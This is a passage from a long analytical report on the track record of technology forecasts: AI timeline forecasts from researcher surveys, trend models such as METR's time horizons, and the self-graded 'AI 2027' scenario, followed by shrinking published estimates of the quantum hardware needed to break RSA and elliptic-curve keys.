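Brooks acknowledges what he missed. He correctly predicted that a new "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from research that was already published, but he did not foresee that it would be large language models. He also did not foresee how often SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would fly. It launched 46 times in its first eight years and had reached a total of 582 launches by the start of 2026. He was too optimistic about electric cars, even though people called him a pessimist. He thought they might make up 30% of American car sales as early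 as 2027, but their share in 2025 was below 8.5%.

The scores he gave his AI predictions are also open to question. He had predicted that a conversational system with long-term context would be in use by 2025, and he judged this too optimistic. But by 2025 ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations, so another judge might have called the prediction correct.

### What forecasters see well and badly

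Steady trends help forecasters who choose the right one. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. He based this on a current gain of almost half a year annually, but the American figure was about 0.2 years. A forecast of the actual growth in Falcon 9 launches would have looked just as reckless, but it would have been correct. A trend is more trustworthy if the forecaster knows what drives it and what could stop it.

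Forecasters may predict a trend correctly and still misjudge how people will use a technology. In 1998, Dixon foresaw that telephone lines would get much cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005, but people bought mobile phones instead.

Older evidence suggests this mistake is common. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions Americans made in that period and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. The low score for economic forecasts in Mullins's study is consistent with this, although most of those forecasts were not about technology.

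Wise also found that technical expertise helped only slightly at best, and that specialists did no better in their own field. Some insiders have made impressive forecasts. In the mid-1990s, for example, Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives understood early that the web browser could become a platform as important as Windows. But we remember their memos because they were right, so the memos are poor evidence that insiders are usually right.

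### Why the record is thin

Vague wording is the most obvious problem. The RAND study of 1964 predicted that by 1984 soldiers would carry a lightweight rocket weapon, although the bazooka had existed since 1942. Mullins and colleagues assumed they had misunderstood what the forecasters meant. Of the forecasts they checked, 41% required at least moderate interpretation of the wording or the data, and they left out more than 300 others because they lacked time or good data.

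The surviving forecasts are also an unusual group. Open Philanthropy chose documents partly for their analytical rigour, so the average forecast of the time may have been worse. Karnofsky picked three writers famous for their fiction, to avoid selecting people for having been right, but one reader replied that writers whose imagined futures soon looked ridiculous may have been less likely to become classics. Forecasts from the same document tend to share assumptions, so 423 forecasts from 16 documents provide much less evidence than 423 independent ones would.

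Very few forecasters recorded what they expected not to happen. Kott and Perconti describe one exception, a 1981 set of 18 scenarios for mental health care. The forecasters expected nine of them to happen by 2011 and nine not to, and they were right about 13. Coin tosses would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably had some skill, but this is a single small study.

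Few forecasts made decades ahead came with probabilities, and few of those that did have reached their deadlines. Researchers can therefore count how often long-range forecasts came true but usually can't measure their calibration. The probabilities that people now attach to events in the 2040s may be an improvement, but nobody can check that yet.

### What this implies for the three technologies

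These results give a rough starting point for each technology, before considering any specific evidence. Suppose someone predicts today that a technology will arrive in 2046. Under Mullins's rule, the forecast succeeds if the technology arrives between 2040 and 2052. Technology forecasts in that study succeeded 37% of the time, so this one would have a little better than a one-in-three chance. Otherwise, the technology would arrive earlier or later, or not at all.

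Forecasts of AI capabilities close to existing ones deserve better odds than that, because AI is an information technology and its main inputs, such as computing power, have grown along measurable trends. The advantage shrinks for superintelligence, because no past trend extends that far, and for AGI, because judges could disagree for years about whether it had arrived. Surveys of AI researchers are a form of expert opinion, and forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded only 16% of the time in Mullins's study, although that figure is based on one old document.

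Quantum computing handles information, but its progress depends on difficult physical engineering, so the 80% success rate of the 1967 computing forecasts is too high to expect here. Forecasters can, however, measure trends in error rates and numbers of qubits. Forecasts about its most feared use, breaking encryption, are also unusually easy to score, since a machine either breaks a given key or doesn't. Forecasters should find it easier to predict what a quantum computer will do than when it will do it.

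Forecasts for humanoid robots start with the poorest odds of the three. Like self-driving cars, these robots are physical machines that must work safely around people, and the executives' forecasts for those cars failed badly. Definitions may also drift as they did for the cars, for instance if companies sell "autonomous" robots that depend on remote operators. Forecasters should therefore state now how much human help their forecasts allow.

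A forecast that any of these technologies will decide the rivalry between states by a certain date requires much more to happen. The technology has to work on time, spread widely enough to matter and benefit one state more than its rivals. If each step had a 60% chance once the previous ones had happened, the forecast would have about a 22% chance (0.6³) of coming true. The last two steps concern the effects of technology, which forecasters have been worst at predicting, so 60% may be too high for those steps.

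## How forecasts of advanced AI have fared, and what they say now

The pioneers of AI expected human-level machines decades too soon. In the past few years, most forecasters have made the opposite mistake and underestimated how fast AI systems would improve. Widely quoted dates for AGI and similar milestones now run from 2027 to 2047. Those who favor the early dates and those who favor the late ones each accuse the other side of repeating one of these mistakes.

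### Early predictions that failed

In 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year earlier a program called EQP had proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. Simon was right about what computers would do, but both achievements came after about 40 years instead of ten.

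He later made a bolder prediction, writing in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation. All these deadlines passed long before any machine came close to these abilities.

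These were leaders of the field, and their failed forecasts are famous partly because they were so bold. Their colleagues were more cautious. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a computer with adult human intelligence. According to *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, only 1% chose ten years and 17% chose 20, while 25% chose more than 50. At a 2006 conference marking the field's 50th anniversary, 41% of those who answered a similar question chose more than 50 years and another 41% chose "never".

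Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions about when human-level AI would arrive. They found that forecasters tended to place it 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were writing. They also found that experts' predictions closely resembled both non-experts' predictions and earlier ones that had already failed. Sarma and colleagues add that this pattern comes from a limited set of data.

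A forecast of 20 years is almost uninformative if the date always stays 20 years away, but recent forecasts have not followed that pattern. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, so the expected wait fell from about 50 years to about seven. Some old forecasts may also prove accurate. In a 1993 paper for NASA, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Fisher and Severini count the paper among the founding texts of the idea of a technological singularity.

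### What company leaders have promised

The heads of AI companies have made many dated claims since 2024, and some have come due.

| Claim | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than the smartest human, probably in 2025 and within two years | Wrong. AI beats the best people at some intellectual work but not at all of it |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025: AI agents may start work in 2025 and materially change companies' output | Partly right. Agents arrived, mainly for programming, but their effect on output in 2025 was hard to detect |
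| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025: AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Wrong for the industry as a whole. In October 2025 Amodei said it was true inside Anthropic |
| Altman, June 2025: systems that reach new insights will probably arrive in 2026 | Right, at least in mathematics |
| Anthropic, March 2025: "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, January 2026: Nobel-level performance in several fields within one to two years | Not yet due; arguably met in mathematics |

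The narrower forecasts have been more accurate. Altman's prediction about new insights could come true through success in a single field, while Musk predicted that AI would surpass people in every field. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" is closer to Musk's, since such a system would have to match Nobel prize winners in most disciplines and work alone for days or weeks. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports that forecast, but every model fell short in Epoch AI's November tests, which is evidence against it.

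Company leaders know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but they also use their predictions to raise money. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies spending the most are often those with the boldest timelines, so their spending can't independently confirm those timelines. A company that doubted the timelines might still spend heavily because it feared a competitor would develop advanced AI first.

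### Progress that beat the forecasts

The best evidence of the opposite error comes from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Over about four months, 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, estimated the chances of many events and tried to persuade one another. In 2025 the institute checked the questions whose deadlines had passed. The table gives the average probabilities that the two groups assigned to what happened.

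| What happened by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The typical superforecaster had expected this in 2035 and the typical expert in 2030. On that question alone, the superforecasters' average probability has a Brier score of about 0.95 and the experts' about 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

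Professional forecasters had made the same mistake a year earlier in a contest that the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned. They expected the best score on MATH in June 2022 to be about 13%, but it was 50%.

These misses are not fully independent, because one wave of progress in language models caused all of them. A forecaster who underestimated that progress would get every question wrong. The tests also have clear right answers, and AI has improved fastest on tasks of that kind. The misses show that good general forecasters underestimated AI's progress on exams, but not that they are equally wrong about AGI.

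In 2025 the institute asked a panel of experts about harder problems. They estimated how likely AI was to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved in November 2026, about a year after the panel's results appeared.

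### Surveys of AI researchers

The large surveys form a series, but the wording of the question changed after the first of them.

| Year asked | Event | Median date for a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 | About 27 |
| 2016 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply (HLMI) | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | HLMI | 2060 | 38 |
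| 2023 | HLMI | 2047 | 24 |
| 2022 | Full automation of labour | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 | 93 |

Müller and Bostrom ran the earliest of these surveys, and 170 of the 549 people they invited responded. The largest group of respondents, 72 people, came from two conferences on general AI that Müller and Bostrom had helped to organise or host, where interest in the subject was unusually strong. This group's median was 2040. The other three groups, which included some of the most-cited AI researchers, gave medians of 2048 to 2050, so the overall figure of 2040 depends heavily on who responded.

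Respondents also estimated how soon superintelligence would follow human-level machines. The median estimates were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within 30 years. The most-cited researchers gave 5% and 50%, while the conference group gave 15% and 90%. Most respondents therefore expected the transition to take years or decades.

The later surveys, by Grace and colleagues, are much larger. The HLMI date hardly changed in the six years between the first two rounds, but it became 13 years earlier in the single year to late 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both appeared between the last two rounds, and respondents seem to have reacted to visible progress rather than anticipated it. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 round as the latest large survey, but its dates reflect opinion from before AI agents could do much useful work.

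The 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation of labour remains the strangest result. Two features of the survey probably explain much of it. Before answering the question about full automation, respondents had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and name one they thought would be among the last for machines to take over. Respondents who answered the HLMI question did not. Having just thought of a job that is hard to automate, people may well give a later date for all jobs.

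The way the dates are calculated can then turn a moderate disagreement about probability into a large one about dates. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%. Such a curve rises slowly far into the future. If it rises by 0.4 percentage points a year, for example, a group whose probabilities are 20 points lower will reach 50% half a century later. Even when the definition stays the same, the form of the question can move the date by 10 to 15 years, according to Sarma and colleagues.

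### How trend-based forecasts work

Many forecasters now extend a measured trend instead of asking for opinions. An influential early example, a 2020 model by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, estimated the computing power needed to train a system comparable to the human brain and when someone would be able to afford it. Its median estimate was around 2050. Later analysts used faster trends in similar models and got dates around 2030. But estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of a thousand or more, and a modest change in such assumptions can move the forecast by decades.

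METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced a more direct measure in 2025. Its researchers assembled software tasks and recorded how long skilled people took on each. They ran AI agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve showing how each agent's success rate fell as the tasks got longer. An agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. An agent with a horizon of five hours would succeed at about half the tasks that take a skilled person five hours.

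From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled roughly every seven months, or 210 days. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. A horizon of H that doubles every D days will be H × 2^(t/D) after t days. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of almost five hours. The table shows when the horizon would reach longer tasks if either trend continued from there.

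| Length of task for a person | Doubling every 210 days | Doubling every 135 days |
|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | August 2027 | January 2027 |
| About one working month (160 hours) | October 2028 | September 2027 |
| About one working year (2,000 hours) | November 2030 | February 2029 |

The table's starting point is very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than 20, a gap equal to about two years of progress at the slower rate. The starting point also depends on the choice of a 50% success rate. At 80%, METR estimated a horizon of only 27 minutes for the same model. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised would care more about the 80% figure.

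It is also unclear how far the trend would have to continue before AI could handle real projects. METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to score, whereas real projects involve colleagues, unwritten knowledge and changing goals. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, considers these problems serious. It doubts that any particular horizon marks the point at which AI could replace all programmers, and notes that experts disagree about whether the doubling time will keep shrinking.

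For this reason the group now gives more weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates the time left until there is an "automated coder", an AI system so useful that a company would rather lose its human programmers than lose it. The simplest model assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. The time left is then the doubling time multiplied by log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)), where u is the current uplift and U is the uplift at which AI becomes an automated coder.

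In August, Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. The doubling applies to the uplift minus 1, which must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the date at May 2028. But the evidence for an uplift of 2 is thin. METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study that probably missed some of the keenest users, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027.

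People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an early-2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the gap between belief and measurement is a good reason to distrust employee surveys. Lifland and colleagues accept that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate the uplift, but reply that the growth rate would still be right if the staff overestimated by a steady amount.

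### Grading "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it describes events month by month. Even when it came out in April 2025, its title exaggerated its lead author's confidence in that year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the start of runaway AI progress moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The team kept 2027 in the title because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year.

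In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that progress had run at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. It considered the early-2026 chapter, on coding automation, very accurate. The scenario's forecast that Chinese models would be around six months behind the best American ones was also about right, since the project measured a gap of about seven months.

The mid-2026 chapter did worse. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's main AI projects and makes acquiring chips for them a national priority, but the group saw no sign of either. Anthropic and OpenAI also had not reached the level of security that the scenario gives its leading company. The largest numerical error was in the forecast of how prominent AI would be in public opinion, since the survey the group had chosen showed no change.

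This is a good record for such a detailed scenario, but its creators graded it themselves. They dropped predictions from 2025 that they considered out of date and, for lack of data, did not score the predicted computing budget of the largest Chinese company. An independent grader with a fixed list of predictions might have reached a different percentage.

The team has also revised its forecasts repeatedly. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had, largely because the team assumed smaller speed-ups from partly automated research. Three months later AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed some of that change.

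| Date of forecast | Event | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Start of runaway AI progress | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Start of runaway AI progress | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |

Kokotajlo's colleagues were less confident. In August, Halstead's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

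The largest change came on 10 November. METR, which had been studying Anthropic from the inside, estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Its researchers guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone, five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

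They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Several simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. In the simulations from their main model that matched a speed-up of 1.7, the median date was February 2027.

That last result calls for caution because it relies on the small fraction of simulations that matched a surprising observation. The surprise may mean that AI really is speeding up research faster than the team thought, or that METR's estimate is too high. At the bottom of METR's range, AI would speed up research by a factor of only about 1.2. The extrapolations are also not independent, since several use data from the same company. In August the group had acknowledged that it might have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed its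 existing views.

### Current estimates for AGI

The latest estimates differ in what they predict as well as when.

| Forecast | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | HLMI | 50% by 2047 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI, as the platform defines it | 50% by about 2033 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | 35 to 65% before 2028 |

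Metaculus's best-known question about AGI defines it with a checklist. A single system must pass a long Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person; do well on tests of knowledge and programming; and assemble a complicated model car from the kit's instructions. A system could meet all these conditions and still be unable to do many jobs. A highly intelligent system would also fail if it lacked a robot dexterous enough to build the car.

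As of May 2026, the average forecast for AGI across several forecasting platforms was 2031, with an 80% range from 2027 to 2043. These figures all predate METR's report on Anthropic. The median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects AI to have had the impact of a "technology of the century" by 2040, though the panel gives no single date for AGI.

The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues is among the boldest from people who publish their methods, and several well-informed readers think it is too bold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also argues that people who changed their minds because of METR's report should have done so months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing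 how fast they were progressing.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a more fundamental objection. METR's evidence is about the automation of AI research, but the forecast also assumes that an excellent AI researcher would quickly lead to a system that surpasses experts in every other field. People with longer timelines doubt this step because improvement in other fields may require data that are slow to collect. METR's report does not address this doubt, so it should not change their minds. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration, which would mean that AI contributed less to it.

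The objection is strong because a laboratory can test an idea for training AI within hours, while a company that wants an AI to run a hospital has to wait to see how its patients fare. Lifland and colleagues could answer that a superhuman researcher would find ways for AI to learn from fewer examples. Nobody has yet observed enough of this step to say who is right.

### Current estimates for superintelligence

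Forecasts of superintelligence are rarer and even harder to compare, because forecasters define the word differently. The AI Futures Project defines it as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Tadepalli and others use the word for a system that matches or exceeds top experts, and Mowshowitz sometimes uses it for one that can fully automate AI research. Google DeepMind's definition is much more demanding than any of these, since it requires outperforming tens of thousands of experts. "Superintelligence in 2027" can therefore mean something much weaker than the technology described in the theories of a decisive advantage.

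Most of the early dates come from the same few models. The AI Futures Project's model produced the late-2028 median that Jaffe and Sherburn reported. Lifland and colleagues also cite a simpler model by the researcher Tom Davidson. It gives a date about a year from now, but only if better software alone can keep progress accelerating. Mowshowitz reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

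At the slow end, combining the 2023 survey's date for HLMI with Müller and Bostrom's estimate of the transition would put superintelligence somewhere between the late 2040s and the late 2070s. The two sources come from different decades and used different respondents and definitions, and the calculation mainly shows how weak the surveys are as evidence about superintelligence. Some researchers also expect a long gap because a shortage of hardware, data or ideas that AI can't easily supply could slow progress. Sarma and colleagues describe a version of this view in which a decade or more separates fully automated AI research from superintelligence.

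### Why nobody has a track record

AGI has not arrived, so nobody has a record of predicting it correctly. Sarma and colleagues call this the lack of resolved forecasts, and it affects every forecasting method. Superforecasters have good records on precise questions with near deadlines, but that skill may not carry over to vague events decades away. AI researchers know the technology but have seldom practised forecasting. In the 2022 tournament, the two groups still disagreed widely about the dangers of AI after months of discussion, and there is no evidence about which kind of expertise deserves more weight.

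The tests that forecasters use as milestones also become less useful over time. GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023, and soon most leading models' scores were too close for the test to distinguish them. Some of the improvement may have come from models seeing the questions during training. In one experiment, researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU questions, and GPT-4 guessed the missing option correctly 57% of the time. A forecast about a test score can therefore come true without the model having the ability the test was meant to measure.

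Sarma and colleagues consider the direction in which forecasts have moved more reliable than any specific date. Since 2020, surveys, forecasting platforms and models have all shifted to earlier dates, whichever definition of advanced AI they use. But the people behind these methods read the same news and often know each other, so they can all be wrong in the same way.

### Forecasts that change what happens

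AI forecasts, unlike weather forecasts, affect what they predict. Sarma and colleagues compare them with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Chip companies helped make it true by using it as a shared timetable, since any company that fell behind would lose customers. Forecasts of early AGI similarly attract money and talent, which may make AGI arrive sooner.

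They can also delay it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warns that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow the process down. In late November, Anthropic committed to waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research.

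*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait for each new AI model would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are short because research would continue with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes Anthropic's plan but thinks it falls far short, and calls for a pause in AI research followed by an international agreement.

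This makes the forecasts harder to score. Since August the AI Futures Project has predicted what will happen if development goes as fast as technically possible. If companies or governments slow down substantially and no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong. A government could adopt a slowdown because of the forecast, and critics would then cite the missed date as proof that the warning was foolish. Forecasters could reduce this problem by saying now what would count as a substantial slowdown. A 14-day wait has little effect in their own model, so it should hardly count.

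### Observations that would separate short from long timelines

The speed of AI research is the most useful thing to watch. If a superhuman AI researcher is a year away, the speed-up from AI should rise far above 1.7 times during 2027, and outsiders with access to a company's records should be able to confirm it. If METR repeats its study in mid-2027 and finds a speed-up still near 1.7, or traces most of it to extra computing power, the short timelines will look much less likely. Controlled experiments with programmers would also help, because they don't depend on what employees believe about their own productivity.

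Hiring will also help test the forecasts for 2027, because a company with a system better than its entire research staff would have little reason to recruit more researchers, except to check the system's work. If the leading companies are still competing for ordinary researchers at the end of 2028, and there has been no deliberate slowdown, those forecasts will clearly have failed.

Long timelines would become much less plausible if AI agents could reliably finish software projects that take a person several weeks. Sarma and colleagues also recommend watching for this sign. The agents would need to succeed most of the time on projects that nobody had prepared for them, not just on half of a set of tidy tasks.

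Forecasts about AI's ability to do AI research need separate evidence before they can be extended to other fields. Sarma and colleagues suggest checking whether models from the next generation of training runs, which will cost $10 billion or more each, can handle new kinds of problems. If those models improve as quickly in fields with slow or ambiguous feedback, such as management or laboratory biology, as they do in mathematics and programming, Tadepalli's objection will be much weaker. If AI dominates AI research by 2028 but still performs poorly in those fields, AGI could remain many years away even though the forecasts about research were right.

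## How forecasts of quantum computing have fared, and what they say now

When a quantum computer will break today's encryption depends on how large a machine the attack needs and how large a machine anyone can build. Since 2019, researchers have cut the estimated requirement from 20 million physical qubits to about 20,000, though only by assuming hardware much better than today's. Over the same period, the machines that compute well enough to correct errors have grown from about 50 qubits to a few hundred at most. Forecasters who expected no codebreaking machine by now were right, but the shrinking requirement has made some of their forecasts for later years obsolete.

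### From 20 million qubits to one million

To estimate the resources an attack would need, researchers first count the logical qubits and Toffoli gates it requires. A Toffoli gate flips one of three qubits only if the other two are both 1. These gates are slow on an error-corrected machine, so their number largely determines the run time. The researchers then choose assumptions about the hardware and calculate how many physical qubits the attack would need.

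Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that 20 million physical qubits could break RSA-2048, the common version of RSA with 2,048-bit keys. They assumed superconducting qubits on a flat grid, each linked only to its nearest neighbours, with one error per thousand operations and a round of error correction every microsecond. Craig Gidney, who works at Google, kept those assumptions in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025) and lowered the estimate to below one million.

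Part of the saving came from changes to the arithmetic. Researchers had widely assumed that an attack on an n-bit number needed at least n logical qubits to hold the number during the calculation. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher avoided this by replacing one calculation on huge numbers with many calculations on small remainders. They kept only a small part of the combined result, so the machine could reuse a small workspace. Their version needed about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, compared with 3 billion in the 2019 design. Gidney cut the gate count to 6.5 billion and needed only about 1,400 logical qubits, compared with about 6,200 in the 2019 design.

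The other large saving came from storage. Most logical qubits are idle at any moment, and Gidney packs the idle ones about three times as densely as the active ones.

| Part of Gidney's machine | Logical qubits | Physical qubits for each | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle storage | 1,280 | 430 | 550,400 |
| Active storage | 131 | 1,352 | 177,112 |
| Computing area | 126 | 1,352 | 170,352 |
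| Total | 1,537 | | 897,864 |

Without the denser packing, the same machine would need about 2.1 million physical qubits. One run takes 12 hours, and the attack needs about nine successful runs, so the whole job takes five days. Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten under the same hardware assumptions.

Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys and need fewer operations to break. In March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues estimated in the Google-led paper *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could break a 256-bit key in 18 to 23 minutes. They kept their circuits secret but published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets outsiders check that circuits of the stated size exist without seeing them. The secrecy achieved little, because an independent researcher published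 a comparable design three months later. According to Żarski and colleagues, an open competition then further reduced the resources needed by late July, partly with AI's help.

### Designs with around 20,000 qubits

The next large drop came mainly from more efficient error correction and different hardware. In Gidney's active storage, the surface code, the standard choice for a flat grid, uses more than a thousand physical qubits for each logical qubit. Newer codes, called quantum low-density parity-check codes, compare qubits that are far apart and can protect many logical qubits in one block. The long-distance wiring this requires is difficult on a chip, but machines that use atoms or ions can move their qubits next to each other.

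In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply such codes to atoms held in place by laser light. One of their blocks stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 atoms, plus extra atoms for the checks. They estimate that a computer with 10,000 to 26,000 atoms could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. The fastest version would take about ten days (the abstract gives "just a few days"), and the slowest would take nearly three years.

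In September 2026 the company IonQ published *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* (Häner, Tripier and colleagues, 2026), which calculates that a quantum computer with 19,397 trapped ions could attack a key on the curve that Bitcoin uses, with a 63% chance of success in each attempt.

The French company Alice & Bob uses a different kind of qubit, the cat qubit, which is a superconducting circuit that stores information in two opposite states of an electromagnetic wave. Adding photons to the wave makes bit flips, in which a 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse, exponentially rarer, while phase flips, the other kind of error, become only proportionally more common. Error correction can then focus on phase flips. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 22,593 cat qubits could break RSA-2048 in just over three days.

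The last column of the table is the number of qubits multiplied by the run time in days, a rough measure of the total work.

| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Main hardware assumptions | Run time | Qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million, superconducting | Flat grid, 0.1% error | 8 hours | 6.7 million |
| Gidney, May 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million, superconducting | Flat grid, 0.1% error | 5 days | 4.5 million |
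| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000, superconducting | Flat grid, 0.1% error | 18 to 23 minutes | Up to 8,000 |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 10,000 to 26,000 atoms | Movable atoms, 0.1% error | 10 days to about 3 years | 260,000 for the fastest |
| Häner and colleagues, September 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 19,397 ions | Movable ions, 0.01% error | 26 days per attempt | 500,000 |
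| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 cat qubits | 0.05% phase flips, almost no bit flips | 3 days | 71,000 |

### Why the numbers are hard to compare

Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* traces the number of qubits required from tens of millions to one million, then 100,000, then 10,000. That sequence makes progress look smoother than it was. Between 2019 and 2025 Gidney cut the number of qubits by a factor of 22, mostly by letting the computation run longer, so the qubit-days (qubits multiplied by running time in days) fell by only a third. The design with 100,000 superconducting qubits needs nearly a month, and each qubit must connect to ten others across the chip. The design with 10,000 atoms would run for years.

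Run time limits how many keys an attacker could break. Google's hypothetical machine could break more than 20,000 a year. IonQ's would need about 41 days per key, including failed attempts, so it could break about nine a year. Those nine might still be very valuable if they controlled large cryptocurrency accounts or were used to sign a government's software updates. But many internet connections use a new key each time, so a machine this slow could decrypt only a tiny fraction of recorded traffic.

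The small designs also leave little room for error. The blog post *IonQ Compiles Shor's Attack on secp256k1 Down to 19,397 Ions* (2026) reruns IonQ's formula with an error rate of 0.015% instead of 0.01%, and finds that memory failures alone would ruin 89% of attempts. IonQ's scientists have achieved the 0.01% rate, but only on two ions. Pappalardo and colleagues assume a cat qubit goes about 100 years between bit flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If that interval were only an hour, their design would need about 45,000 qubits.

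IonQ's estimate doesn't apply to other elliptic curves either. Bitcoin's curve uses a prime number whose form simplifies the arithmetic. The curve that secures much of the web lacks this shortcut. According to the blog post, an attack without it takes 84 million Toffoli gates instead of 58 million in the open design from June.

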